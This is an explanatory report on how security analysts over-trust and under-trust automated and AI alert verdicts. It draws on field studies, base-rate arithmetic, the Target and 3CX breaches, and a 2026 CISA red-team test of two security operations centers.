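# Over-trust and under-trust of AI security recommendations by analysts under time pressure

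## What security analysts do and what it means to trust a tool too much or too little

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team and the systems that watch an organization's computers for attacks and respond to them. Detection tools send the SOC alerts about activity that may be malicious. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so analysts start with triage, a quick judgment about whether to close each alert, investigate it or pass it on. Increasingly, an AI system examines the alert first and labels it malicious or benign, and a human analyst decides what to do with that label.

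Over-trust means accepting a tool's verdicts more readily than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust means dismissing or ignoring them more readily than its accuracy warrants. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described both in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before SOCs used language models. Security work adds its own difficulties: very few alerts are real attacks, analysts often have only minutes to decide, and a missed attack may go unnoticed for weeks.

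### The path of one alert

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched junior analysts at a commercial SOC that monitors a European university and several smaller companies. Their account lets us follow a single alert, such as one raised when a client's laptop contacts an internet address that attackers use to control infected machines.

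Sensor software on the client's network compares passing traffic with signatures, which are written patterns of known attacks. A second set of rules checks server and firewall logs in the same way. A match produces an alert, which goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), the central system that stores alerts and displays them to analysts. A tier-1 analyst, the most junior grade, opens the alert and looks for signs of a successful attack. If there are any, the analyst sends the alert and the evidence to a more experienced tier-2 analyst. The tier-1 analyst dismisses everything else, including failed attacks, harmless scans, minor policy breaches and false positives (harmless items that the tool flagged as malicious).

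If tier 2 agrees that the laptop is infected, someone tells the client, cuts the laptop off from the network and looks for other machines the intruder has reached. Many organizations also have endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on laptops and servers that raises alerts about suspicious behavior and can isolate the machine. But the steps after tier 1 happen only if tier 1 passes the alert on. Kersten and colleagues point out that wrongly dismissing an alert at tier 1 can considerably delay the discovery of an attack.

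For the study, five analysts investigated alerts while thinking aloud. All were interns about three months into the job, which is how this SOC normally staffs its first tier. Real attacks were too rare to wait for, so the researchers replayed ten into the sensors, which produced 22 alerts. Another 178 came from the SOC's everyday traffic. Two analysts investigated each alert separately, for a total of 400 investigations.

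The investigations were short, with a median of four actions, such as opening a log or looking up an address, and eight for alerts that belonged to a real attack. In 97% of cases the analyst looked at context, meaning what the client's own machine had been doing. Fewer investigations covered evidence about the attacker (58%), the rule that had fired (53%), or related and earlier alerts (48%). Analysts often looked for a reason to close the alert. One began a simple scan alert by checking whether the log showed any response, hoping to find a failed connection that would be enough to close it. In 24 investigations, a "404", the standard web message that a page does not exist, was a direct reason to dismiss the alert. Analysts also relied a good deal on memory. They remarked that a certain alert "happens quite often", but they searched the SIEM only once to see how often an alert had fired before.

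These analysts had shortcuts for dismissing alerts before any AI offered them another one. Their shortcuts were reasonable, since a failed connection did no harm and an alert that has been harmless fifty times will probably be harmless again.

A year later the same researchers gave four new interns a support panel inside the SIEM. The panel listed the kinds of information worth collecting and fetched some of them automatically, but gave no verdict. The interns looked at the rule in all 36 of their investigations and at related alerts in 89% of them. Their median number of actions on real attacks fell to 5.5. The researchers found no such reduction on harmless alerts, and some of the extra checking was unproductive. One analyst kept investigating after establishing that no connection had succeeded, admitted to not really understanding the attack, and closed the alert anyway. Four interns are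 too few to settle much, and they were compared with an earlier cohort, not a randomized group. Still, the results suggest that the information shown to analysts changes what they look at, even when it doesn't include a verdict.

About one alert in nine in the experiment belonged to a real attack, which is unrealistically high. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack. According to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*, the security company CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service picks out more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis and sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or about a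 hundred a day. Leads are less processed than alerts, so the two ratios do not measure the same thing, but in both cases no human team could look at everything.

### Where the AI verdict comes in

Ndichu and colleagues' survey of 87 core studies sorts the uses of AI on alerts into four stages. A filter can remove alerts that look harmless before they reach the queue. A ranking model can order the rest or route them to particular people. A correlation system can group alerts that may belong to the same attack. A large language model can summarize an incident, answer the analyst's questions or draft a report. The newest products combine several of these functions in a triage agent, an AI system that investigates an alert by itself and returns a verdict with reasons.

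The stage determines what the analyst sees. A ranking model shows a score or a label, and a triage agent also gives a paragraph of argument. A filter may show only a shorter queue, in which case the analyst has accepted a benign verdict without knowing there was one.

These verdicts are often opaque. Older alerts come from signatures, which are lines of text that one person writes and another can read. In the second Kersten experiment, one analyst read the rule behind an alert and noticed that it matched a fingerprint of how a program opens encrypted connections. Harmless programs can share such a fingerprint with malicious ones, so the analyst knew immediately that the alert was weak evidence. A model that has learned from past alerts has no such rule to read. Ndichu and colleagues write a filter as a mathematical function that takes in a long list of numbers describing an alert and returns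 either pass or suppress. The function depends on numerical settings that training produced and nobody wrote down as a rule. Vendors may also keep the details private from competitors and from attackers who want to evade detection.

A triage agent's written reasons help somewhat, because the analyst can check whether the log entries they cite exist. But a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the verdict, and it will leave out any log entry the agent overlooked. Checking a verdict properly can take almost as much work as repeating the investigation.

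The accuracy of such systems in daily use is also hard to judge. The survey found that few of its core studies took place in working SOCs and most relied on public test data or simulations. Accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to a particular company's alerts.

### How many minutes there are

An intruder who controls one laptop can usually do limited damage. The serious harm tends to follow once the intruder moves to other machines, which security people call lateral movement. CrowdStrike introduced the term "breakout time" for the interval between first access and that first move. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes a year earlier and 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric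 obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

A second vendor, ReliaQuest, reported nearly the same average breakout time, 34 minutes, in its *2026 annual cyber threat report*. The fastest case took four minutes. The figures come from incidents at ReliaQuest's own customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

People often quote a third number with these, although it measures something else. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of the incident-response firm Mandiant, gives a median of 22 seconds between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The median fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in itself, so the second group was not necessarily at a keyboard 22 seconds later. Help Net Security's *Attackers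 are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations followed this pattern, and that in one of them roughly 70 minutes passed before the second group became active.

All of these companies sell detection or response, and they compile the figures from their own customers and cases. They also change what they count. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's August hunting report included automated attacks for the first time, while earlier editions had counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. Not every intruder moves quickly, either. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an intruder stays undetected, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and for espionage cases it was 122 days. The exact number of minutes is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the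 trend toward faster attacks is harder to doubt because several companies with different customers report it. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) summarizes an October report in which Microsoft found that AI had shortened lateral movement, data theft and the search for passwords from days to minutes.

By September 2026, CrowdStrike's own executives were saying that breakout time was no longer a useful metric, because attacks by AI agents leave hardly any gap to measure. One of them told Columbus that a human intruder issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500. The same executive said the company's old target for defenders is "kind of dead". That target was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in sixty.

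An analyst who spends three minutes on each alert gets through nine in 29 minutes. If the alert that matters is tenth in the queue, the intruder has on average already moved by the time the analyst finishes checking it. Even when an attack is detected quickly, the response can take much longer. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, in September 2026, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to mount its first response and nine more hours to contain the attack.

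Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second, worse intrusion. This is sensible given how the hand-offs work, but it is hard on analysts, because there are a great many routine alerts and triage is meant to clear them quickly. A tool that is supposed to identify which alerts are safe to ignore becomes very attractive. Time pressure itself can also change how people use advice.

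### Misuse, disuse and the matching of trust to ability

The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reviewed how people use automation. They call overreliance "misuse" and link it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect or underuse of automation, and it commonly results from false alarms. They attribute many false alarms to designers setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, the share of all cases in which the dangerous condition is present.

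Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give one example of too much trust and one of too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Both failures can occur in the same population. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, start from the finding that human operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

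Lee and See's main contribution is to separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about a tool shape this attitude, which in turn shapes what the person intends to do. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and the time available then influence what the person does.

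In a SOC, what analysts think of an AI tool can differ widely from how they use it. An analyst who thinks poorly of the tool may still accept its benign verdicts because three hundred alerts are waiting, while another who thinks highly of it may check every verdict because the procedure requires it. A questionnaire about trust would give a misleading picture of how either analyst uses the tool, and a count of accepted verdicts would show little about what they think of it. Since breaches follow from what analysts do, over-trust and under-trust are best judged by what they accept and dismiss, though their attitudes help explain those decisions.

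Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two conditions, resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large difference in a tool's ability produces a large difference in trust. An analyst who trusts a tool that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust varies with the task and over time. A tool may be excellent on malicious email attachments and poor on stolen passwords, or good until attackers change their methods. An analyst with a single level of trust in "the AI" will then trust it too much on some alerts and too little on others, even if that level is right on average.

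Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people can base their trust in automation. These are how well it has done (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). An opaque verdict gives the analyst little information about process. The analyst then has to rely on the tool's track record, which is useful only if the analyst finds out when the tool was wrong.

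Automation bias is a related but narrower term. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Accepting a wrong verdict is therefore automation bias only if the analyst had evidence against it, such as a suspicious log entry on the screen. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. Taking a hospital's server offline over a false positive is an error of commission, and never looking at an infected laptop because no tool flagged it is an error of omission. A wrong verdict of "benign" fits both categories to some extent, because an analyst who closes the alert is following a recommendation but also failing to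 pursue an attack.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, makes a more useful distinction for SOC work between two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not taking precautions when it stays silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation.) A malicious verdict corresponds to the alarm and a benign verdict to the silence. Analysts should decide how readily to act on malicious verdicts based on the tool's precision (the share of those verdicts that are right), and how readily to leave alerts alone based on the share of benign verdicts that are right. These two shares can be very different for the same tool.

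### One thousand alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts and 20 of them are real attacks, a base rate of 2%. An AI tool classifies each one as an attack or harmless. It catches 80% of the real attacks, a share known as its recall, and correctly clears 95% of the harmless alerts.

Of the 20 attacks, the tool flags 16 and misses 4. Of the 980 harmless alerts it clears 931 and wrongly flags 49.

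| AI verdict | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 16 | 49 | 65 | 24.6% |
| Benign | 4 | 931 | 935 | 99.6% |

So a malicious verdict is right about one time in four. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless alerts that the tool wrongly flags, is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

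which here gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 24.6%. The weak result comes mostly from the base rate. There are 49 times as many harmless alerts as attacks, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a small one.

An alert with a malicious verdict is about 57 times as likely to be a real attack as one with a benign verdict (24.6% against 0.43%). But during a week with this tool, an analyst finds that three out of four malicious verdicts lead to nothing. Each of these false alarms takes time, and some lead to an embarrassing call to a colleague whose laptop was fine. The analyst can easily conclude that the malicious verdicts aren't worth checking. An analyst who dismisses them will be right 75% of the time but will miss all 16 of the attacks that the tool caught. Dismissing them is under-trust, even though everyday experience seems to support it.

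Analysts learn the opposite lesson from the benign verdicts, which are right 931 times out of 935. The other four are missed attacks, and they make up a fifth of all the attacks. An analyst who spot-checks twenty benign verdicts will most likely find no error, and if nobody checks, the missed attacks go unnoticed until the damage shows. Accepting benign verdicts unchecked feels safe, and in a 2025 Microsoft trial analysts did follow such verdicts when they were wrong.

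Checking all 935 alerts at three minutes each would take almost 47 hours, or nearly six eight-hour shifts, and would find four attacks, about one every twelve hours. Checking the 65 malicious verdicts at the same pace would take three and a quarter hours and find 16 attacks, about one every twelve minutes. The three minutes are an assumption, because Kersten and colleagues counted actions rather than time. A manager with limited staff would not order the full check, and it is hard to call the analyst careless for not doing it.

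Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The tool gives the right verdict on 947 of the 1,000 alerts, or 94.7%. A rule that declared every alert harmless would be right 98% of the time, but it would miss every harmful one.

The example also assumes a higher attack rate than the one in ten thousand that Ndichu and colleagues cite. At their rate, a million alerts contain 100 attacks. The same tool would catch 80 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so about one in 626 of its malicious verdicts would be right. To get back to one in four while still catching 80 attacks, it would have to clear about 99.98% of harmless alerts instead of 95%. The survey credits this point to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, who showed that when attacks are rare, even a highly accurate detector produces more false alarms than people can handle.

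An analyst who accepts all 935 benign verdicts is perhaps not over-trusting the tool on average, since 99.6% of the verdicts are right and checking them all would take six shifts. But suppose that 100 of the 935 concern sign-ins from unfamiliar places, where the tool is weak, and that three of the four missed attacks are among them. A benign verdict is then wrong 3% of the time in that group and about 0.1% of the time elsewhere. Checking the 100 would take five hours and find three attacks. An analyst who knows only the overall figure has no reason to pick out those 100 alerts, and will trust the tool too much on them and about the right amount on everything else.

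## Correct alerts dismissed as false alarms: Target in 2013 and 3CX in 2023

When most of a tool's alerts are false alarms, analysts have good reason to doubt the next one, even though it may be correct. This seems to have happened in two well-known breaches. In 2013, detection software at the US retailer Target flagged malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card numbers, but the company's security team decided the alert could wait. In 2023, security software flagged an update from 3CX, which makes internet phone software. Customers wondered whether the alerts were false positives, and 3CX stopped investigating after one check.

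The tools in both cases were automated detectors, not today's language-model assistants. They raised an alert about a file or program and gave little or no reason for it. The two breaches are therefore better evidence of how people treat a brief alert than of how they treat one with a detailed explanation.

### Target, November and December 2013

The most detailed official timeline is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and outside experts' analyses while Target's own forensic examination was still going on. For the alerts, they relied on an investigation that Bloomberg Businessweek had published two weeks earlier. A Reuters story, printed in The Gazette as *Target missed early alert of credit card data breach* (2014), and the Minneapolis Star Tribune drew on the same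 investigation, so the three accounts of the alerts are largely not independent. The Star Tribune noted that Bloomberg's sources were mostly unnamed.

The thieves first infected computers at Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They used Fazio's stolen login to enter the network and installed two kinds of malware. One ran on the cash registers and copied card data from memory, where it was briefly unencrypted. The other ran on an internal server and moved the stolen data out through the company's firewall. The second kind set off the alerts from Target's $1.6 million detector, made by the security company FireEye.

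| Date | The thieves | Target |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Had probably stolen Fazio's login by now | Received certification under the card industry's security standard |
| November 12 | Entered the network | No known alert |
| November 15–28 | Tested the register malware in a few places | Symantec antivirus flagged malicious behavior on a server around November 28 |
| November 30 | Had infected most registers; installed three variants of the data-moving malware on the server | FireEye raised alerts; the monitoring team in Bangalore notified the security operations center in Minneapolis |
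| December 2–3 | Installed two updates around midnight; began sending data out | FireEye raised more alerts, which the Bangalore team also found |
| December 12 | Still had access | Learned of the breach from the US Justice Department |
| December 15 | Lost their foothold | Confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |
| December 19 | Were selling card data online | Announced the theft of 40 million card records, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs broke the story |

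In January 2014 Target said the thieves had also taken names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers. According to early figures in BGR's *It Turns Out Target Could Have Easily Prevented Its Massive Security Breach*, the company had spent more than $61 million on its response and faced over 90 lawsuits by February 1.

The Justice Department called Target twelve days after the first FireEye alerts. The first two of those days mattered most, because card data had not yet begun to leave the network. Analysts in Minneapolis had far more time than a 29-minute breakout would have allowed. They could have spent a full working day on the alert and still acted before the data began to leave.

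The alert's contents are only partly known. It carried the generic name "malware.binary", which indicates that a file is malicious but not what it does or who is behind it. *Target Ignored Signs of Data Breach*, a post by puddingebola on the discussion site Slashdot, quotes a press account of up to five such alarms, each at the top of FireEye's severity scale. The source is weak, though the number is consistent with the three variants and two updates in the Senate staff's timeline. The detector reportedly also identified the addresses of the outside servers to which the malware would send the data. If so, an analyst who opened the alert could have found much more than its name suggested.

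Accounts differ on what the Minneapolis team did. Bloomberg reported that nobody acted on the alerts. Target's spokeswoman, Molly Snyder, told the Star Tribune that the team had evaluated the activity, acted on it and concluded that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". Target's account is much closer to under-trust, because it implies that analysts reviewed correct alerts and wrongly judged them minor. If no one opened the alerts, the problem was a shortage of attention or staff.

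The Senate staff suggested that the team might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". This is a guess, since Target never published how many alerts of this type its analysts received or how many were real. In Marketplace's *Alarms went off at Target during the security hack* (2014), Anthony Di Bello of the security firm Guidance Software gave the idea some support, pointing out that malware constantly hits the networks of large retailers. That would make even correct malware alerts routine, so an analyst could believe one and still rank it low.

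FireEye's product could also delete malware automatically, but Bloomberg reported that the security team had switched this feature off. If it had been on, it might have deleted the data-moving malware from the server on November 30 without anyone having to decide, although the malware on the registers was a separate program. A team may reasonably want a person to make that decision, because a wrong deletion on a live server can stop a business from working. But as the Senate Commerce Committee's staff pointed out, a company that declines automatic deletion has to follow up the alerts by hand.

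### 3CX, March 2023

The attack on 3CX was a supply chain attack, in which intruders alter a supplier's product so that its customers install the malware themselves. Mandiant, which 3CX hired to investigate, traced the intrusion to an earlier supply chain attack that had compromised another software company's product. CRN's *‘First’ Cyberattack Of Its Kind* reports that Mandiant had never before seen one supply chain attack lead to another. The intruders obtained a 3CX employee's credentials and entered the company's network two days later, according to SecurityWeek. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that Mandiant attributed the operation to North Korean state hackers with financial motives.

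The intruders put malicious code into 3CX's desktop app, and 3CX shipped it to customers as a normal update.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 13 | 3CX signed the altered Windows app |
| March 22 | SentinelOne's software began flagging and blocking the app; customers started posting about the alerts on 3CX's forum |
| March 22–28 | Customers asked whether the alerts were false positives; 3CX tested the file on a public scanning site, found nothing and left it there |
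| March 29 | CrowdStrike reported malicious activity from the app; other security companies followed within hours |
| March 30 | 3CX's chief executive apologized and advised customers to uninstall the app |

The signing date comes from Huntress (2023), a security company that monitors small and mid-sized businesses. SentinelOne (2023) dated the start of a spike in its detections to March 22. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023), published by the Irish government's cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland, gave the same date for the earliest antivirus detections. Customers therefore had a correct verdict for seven days before the industry accepted it. ReversingLabs, which sells software-security tools and has an interest in the story, wrote that the complaints "simmered quietly" during that week.

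3CX's formal account leaves out this week. A later company update dates the first events to March 29, when a third party sent reports. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* describes a forum post in which the chief executive, Nick Galea, gave that evening as the start. But CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* reports a March 30 interview in which Galea said he had seen an antivirus alert the week before and hadn't taken it very seriously. He said security products flagged apps like 3CX's "quite frequently" because of the way internet phone software works. The company uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a site that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and none of them flagged it.

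It is hard to establish how much harm the lost week did. Galea thought hundreds of thousands had probably downloaded the infected update. Huntress sent its customers 2,783 incident reports about the malicious app, from a pool of roughly 8,000 machines running 3CX software. 3CX maintained that the malicious files lay dormant on the vast majority of systems, and CrowdStrike (2023) saw intruders directly operating machines in only a small number of cases. Where the attack did proceed, the intruders' software stole browser data, including browsing history, according to the entry *3CX Supply Chain Attack* in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

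### Why the alert looked wrong

A digital signature on a program shows who signed it and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the program is harmless. The intruders had altered 3CX's app before 3CX signed it, so the signature was genuine. Apple had also scanned the Mac installer for malware and approved it. One of the malicious Windows files appeared to carry a valid Microsoft signature because the attackers exploited a Windows flaw, catalogued in 2013, that makes an altered file look properly signed (Trend Micro, 2023). An analyst who checked the signatures would have found the names of 3CX, Apple and Microsoft, all trusted companies.

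The clean VirusTotal result was also persuasive, because it combined the verdicts of many engines. Suppose that one in 1,000 alerts about an established supplier's update concerns real malware, and that 60 engines scan the file. If each engine independently had a 10% chance of recognizing the malware, the chance that all 60 would miss it would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. Sixty clean results would then cut the probability of malware from one in 1,000 to about one in 550,000, and it would be sensible to close the case.

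But the engines are not independent. Scanning of this kind mostly compares a file with known malware, and in March 2023 nobody had yet catalogued this file. All 60 engines would have passed it whether it was harmless or not, so the probability would have stayed at one in 1,000. Galea's team treated repetitions of one uninformative test as independent evidence.

SentinelOne's software had instead examined what the app did when it ran. Huntress's analysis found that the app loaded an altered library, which opened a second file, decrypted a program hidden inside it and ran that program in memory. An ordinary phone app has little reason to do this. A clean scan of the file gives almost no information about such behavior, so the two results did not really conflict.

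The same caution applies to the customers' complaints. Fifty customer reports of the same SentinelOne alert all depend on one detector, and a faulty rule at SentinelOne would have produced just as many. The evidence became much stronger on March 29, when several companies' products, built on different methods, flagged the app.

The malware's timing also made an ordinary check misleading. Huntress found that the hidden program waited seven days before it contacted the attackers' servers. Anyone who investigated a first-day alert by looking for suspicious connections would probably have found none. The interns in Kersten and colleagues' study often closed alerts on this sort of evidence, and they were usually right to. Elastic, another security vendor, warned that users might see no alerts until the seven days had passed.

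Elastic also told its customers not to create exceptions for the app. An exception makes the tool ignore a program from then on, so it does more damage than dismissing an alert. At Target, a person who did nothing on November 30 had another chance when new alerts arrived on December 2, but a 3CX customer who had made an exception would have had no second alert. SentinelOne's product quarantined the app by default, so customers who did nothing stayed protected. The number of customers who overrode the quarantine is unknown.

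Trusting an alert did not always lead to drastic action, either. Huntress confirmed that the 3CX app was malicious but chose not to cut the affected machines off from the network automatically, because that might have taken its customers' phone systems offline. Instead, it notified the customers and urged them to remove the software. Target may have switched off automatic deletion for a similar reason, so that decision is weak evidence that its team distrusted FireEye.

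### Judging a dismissal after the fact

Snyder began a statement with the phrase "With the benefit of hindsight" in Latin Post's *Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), and Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, used the same words to the Senate committee two weeks later, as Advisen (2014) reported. Target was facing lawsuits and had an incentive to say this, but the point is sound. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The "malware.binary" alert looks like an obvious warning now that the breach is public, but on the morning of November 30 it was one of an unknown number of alerts in the queue.

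On March 29, the week of the 3CX attack, Microsoft was investigating reports that its Defender security product was flagging legitimate web addresses as malicious. The SANS Institute (2023), a security training organization, covered both stories in the same newsletter, and an editor asked whether readers had shaken their heads at the people who disbelieved the 3CX alert. An analyst who dismissed warnings that day because the address or app was familiar would have been right about a Defender warning on a legitimate address but wrong about the SentinelOne warning on the 3CX phone app.

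Breaches are also a biased sample of dismissals, because the public learns about the errors but not about the many correct decisions that came from the same habit. Judging whether Target's analysts trusted FireEye too little would require knowing how many top-severity alerts they received that autumn and what share were real. Nobody has published such numbers for Target or 3CX. Experiments that control a tool's false alarms can provide them, and a staged attack like the US government's 2026 test can provide some of them.

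The size of Target's loss does not by itself justify fully investigating every top-severity alert. Suppose that a proper investigation costs $500 of an analyst's time. Measured against Target's early bill of $61 million, the work pays for itself if the chance that the alert will lead to such a breach is above one in 122,000, and almost any top-severity alert would pass that test. But using the $61 million figure relies on hindsight, since most malware infections at a large retailer cost far less. A team that cannot investigate everything also has to compare each alert with the others in the queue, rather than with doing nothing.

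Judged only by what Target could have known at the time, its failure to act is easier to excuse on November 30 than on December 3. On November 30 it had a generic alert about unfamiliar malware, and an analyst who ranked it low may have been unlucky. By December 3 FireEye had raised a second round of alerts, and another company's antivirus product had already flagged the same server around November 28, so Target had somewhat independent evidence from two products. Visa had also warned in April and August 2013 about memory-copying malware in attacks on retailers, and Target's own security staff had reportedly raised concerns about weaknesses in the payment system.

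Under-trust is a fair description if the analysts in Minneapolis saw all this together and still let it wait. But it seems at least as likely that the Symantec and FireEye alerts sat in separate consoles and nobody connected them. In that case the team lacked context, and more trust in FireEye alone might not have helped. It is unclear from the public record which happened. The Bangalore team passed the alert on as it should have, so the hand-off between cities seems to have worked. It is not publicly known who in Minneapolis had the authority to clean the server, or whether that person ever heard about the alert.

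Companies commonly learned of breaches from outsiders at the time. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said at the hearing that federal agents had notified more than 3,000 companies of intrusions in the previous year (*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015).

The case that 3CX under-trusted the alert is stronger than the case that its customers did. Galea described a general expectation that antivirus alerts about the app were wrong. The company applied that expectation to an alert that differed from the usual ones at least in that it came with a new update and from many customers at once. Lee and See would call this poor specificity. The customers had less information and couldn't inspect how 3CX had built the app, so asking the company was reasonable, but 3CX had found nothing wrong and could only reassure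 them.

It was also unclear who was responsible for deciding whether the alerts were real. Customers asked 3CX, which relied on the antivirus engines, while the security vendor whose product had raised the alert was not directly involved in the discussion. 3CX later admitted that its handling of alerts "needed significant improvement". It set up a forum for security alerts that staff monitor around the clock, where each case is publicly marked as under review, false positive or confirmed. Under the new procedure, 3CX still tells customers to contact their antivirus vendor first and warns that a reply may take some time.

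## One attack method, two security teams: the CISA test of 2026

Outsiders know little about how Target's analysts reached their decision in 2013. They know more about a test by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), because the government testers who played the attackers read the defenders' messages during the attack.

CISA's red team, which attacks organizations at their request to test their defenses, tested two organizations at the same time using similar methods. CISA published the results on August 25, 2026, in an advisory called "A Tale of Two SOCs" (AA26-237A), which did not name the organizations. Organization A is in the government services sector, and Organization B is a water and wastewater utility. A's security staff received alerts about the intrusion but did not stop it. B's staff disconnected the first infected machines from the network within minutes.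 The testers eventually took full control of both networks.

The alerts came from ordinary detection tools, mainly EDR software, not from AI assistants. But each alert carried a severity label, such as low, medium or high, which is a simple kind of machine advice.

### Organization A: alerts nobody answered

The testers found a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send emails from an internal address, which got them onto four workstations. They then exploited weak settings to gain administrator rights over the domain, the system that controls accounts and computers across a Windows network. From there they reached three sensitive business systems and the organization's cloud services, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

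That headline is slightly misleading, because A's tools did detect some of the activity. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) quotes CISA as saying that the SOC received low- and medium-severity EDR alerts and did not respond to them. Thousands of false positives, some with higher severity, "obscured" the real alerts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the testers watched the SOC from inside by reading its email, recording keystrokes and taking screenshots on the analysts' workstations.

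The defenders did look into one real alert, about a server running SCCM (System Center Configuration Manager), a Microsoft product that installs and manages software on an organization's computers. According to *Alert Coverage Week*, from the newsletter Bayou Bytes, the testers followed the defenders' chat about the alert. The defenders tried to find out who owned the server, what it did and how people normally used it. They couldn't, and they marked the alert as a false positive.

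Unlike at Target, there is no doubt here that people looked at a correct alert and rejected it. Their reason was weak because a failed search for the owner, like 3CX's clean scan, was probably about as likely for a real alert as for a false one. If one in 500 such alerts is real, the chance that an alert is real is still about one in 500 after the search fails.

Closing the alert at one in 500 might still seem reasonable if the server's purpose is ignored. But the server installed software on other computers, which made it very useful to an intruder, and CISA recommends protecting such servers as strictly as the machines that run the domain. The defenders couldn't take this into account because they didn't know what the server was for.

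Closing the alert this way may also have done lasting damage. Unless someone corrected the entry, A's records now list a real attack as a false alarm by the tool, and the next analyst who sees a similar alert will find a precedent for closing it. A team that files unexplained alerts as false positives will come to underestimate its tools' accuracy.

### Organization B: three machines in twenty minutes or less

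At B, the testers emailed addresses they had found in public sources, and three users clicked on a malicious link. Each of the resulting infections set off a medium-severity alert that read "An executable file loaded an unexpected DLL file", according to ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website that quotes the advisory at length. A DLL is a file of shared code that programs load as they run. The altered 3CX app had also loaded a tampered DLL. Harmless software can also use DLLs in unusual ways, so the alert was a reason to investigate but didn't prove an attack.

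B's staff isolated the three workstations after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) gives the times in that order, while Starks lists them as 2, 10 and 20. All three were shorter than the 29-minute average breakout time. The staff then analyzed the machines, worked with the engineering team and reinstalled the software before returning them to their users.

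The testers now had no way to continue, so a few insiders at B who knew about the test ran the testers' program on an ordinary machine. This recreated the access that the SOC had cut off, an approach called an "assume breach" test. From that machine the testers found a password in a readable file and used it to take over the domain. They later gained access to every employee's mailbox.

The testers fully compromised both A and B, but they got from a phishing email to A's domain without help, whereas at B they needed the insiders to restore their access. Even at B, relying on the first alert would be risky, because a real intruder who lost three workstations could send more emails or try a method that set off no alert.

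B's staff caught some of the later activity. They isolated a gateway machine next to the utility's industrial control network, and they blocked a compromised cloud account after an automated alert about its sign-in. But Paganini notes that other cloud detections came only after the testers already had access, and his account mentions no alert about the domain takeover. Missing alerts are common. Bayou Bytes cites research by the security company Picus Labs, which ran more than 338 million attack simulations in working networks. The networks logged 58% of the simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%, so in most of the simulations analysts would have had no alert to respond to.

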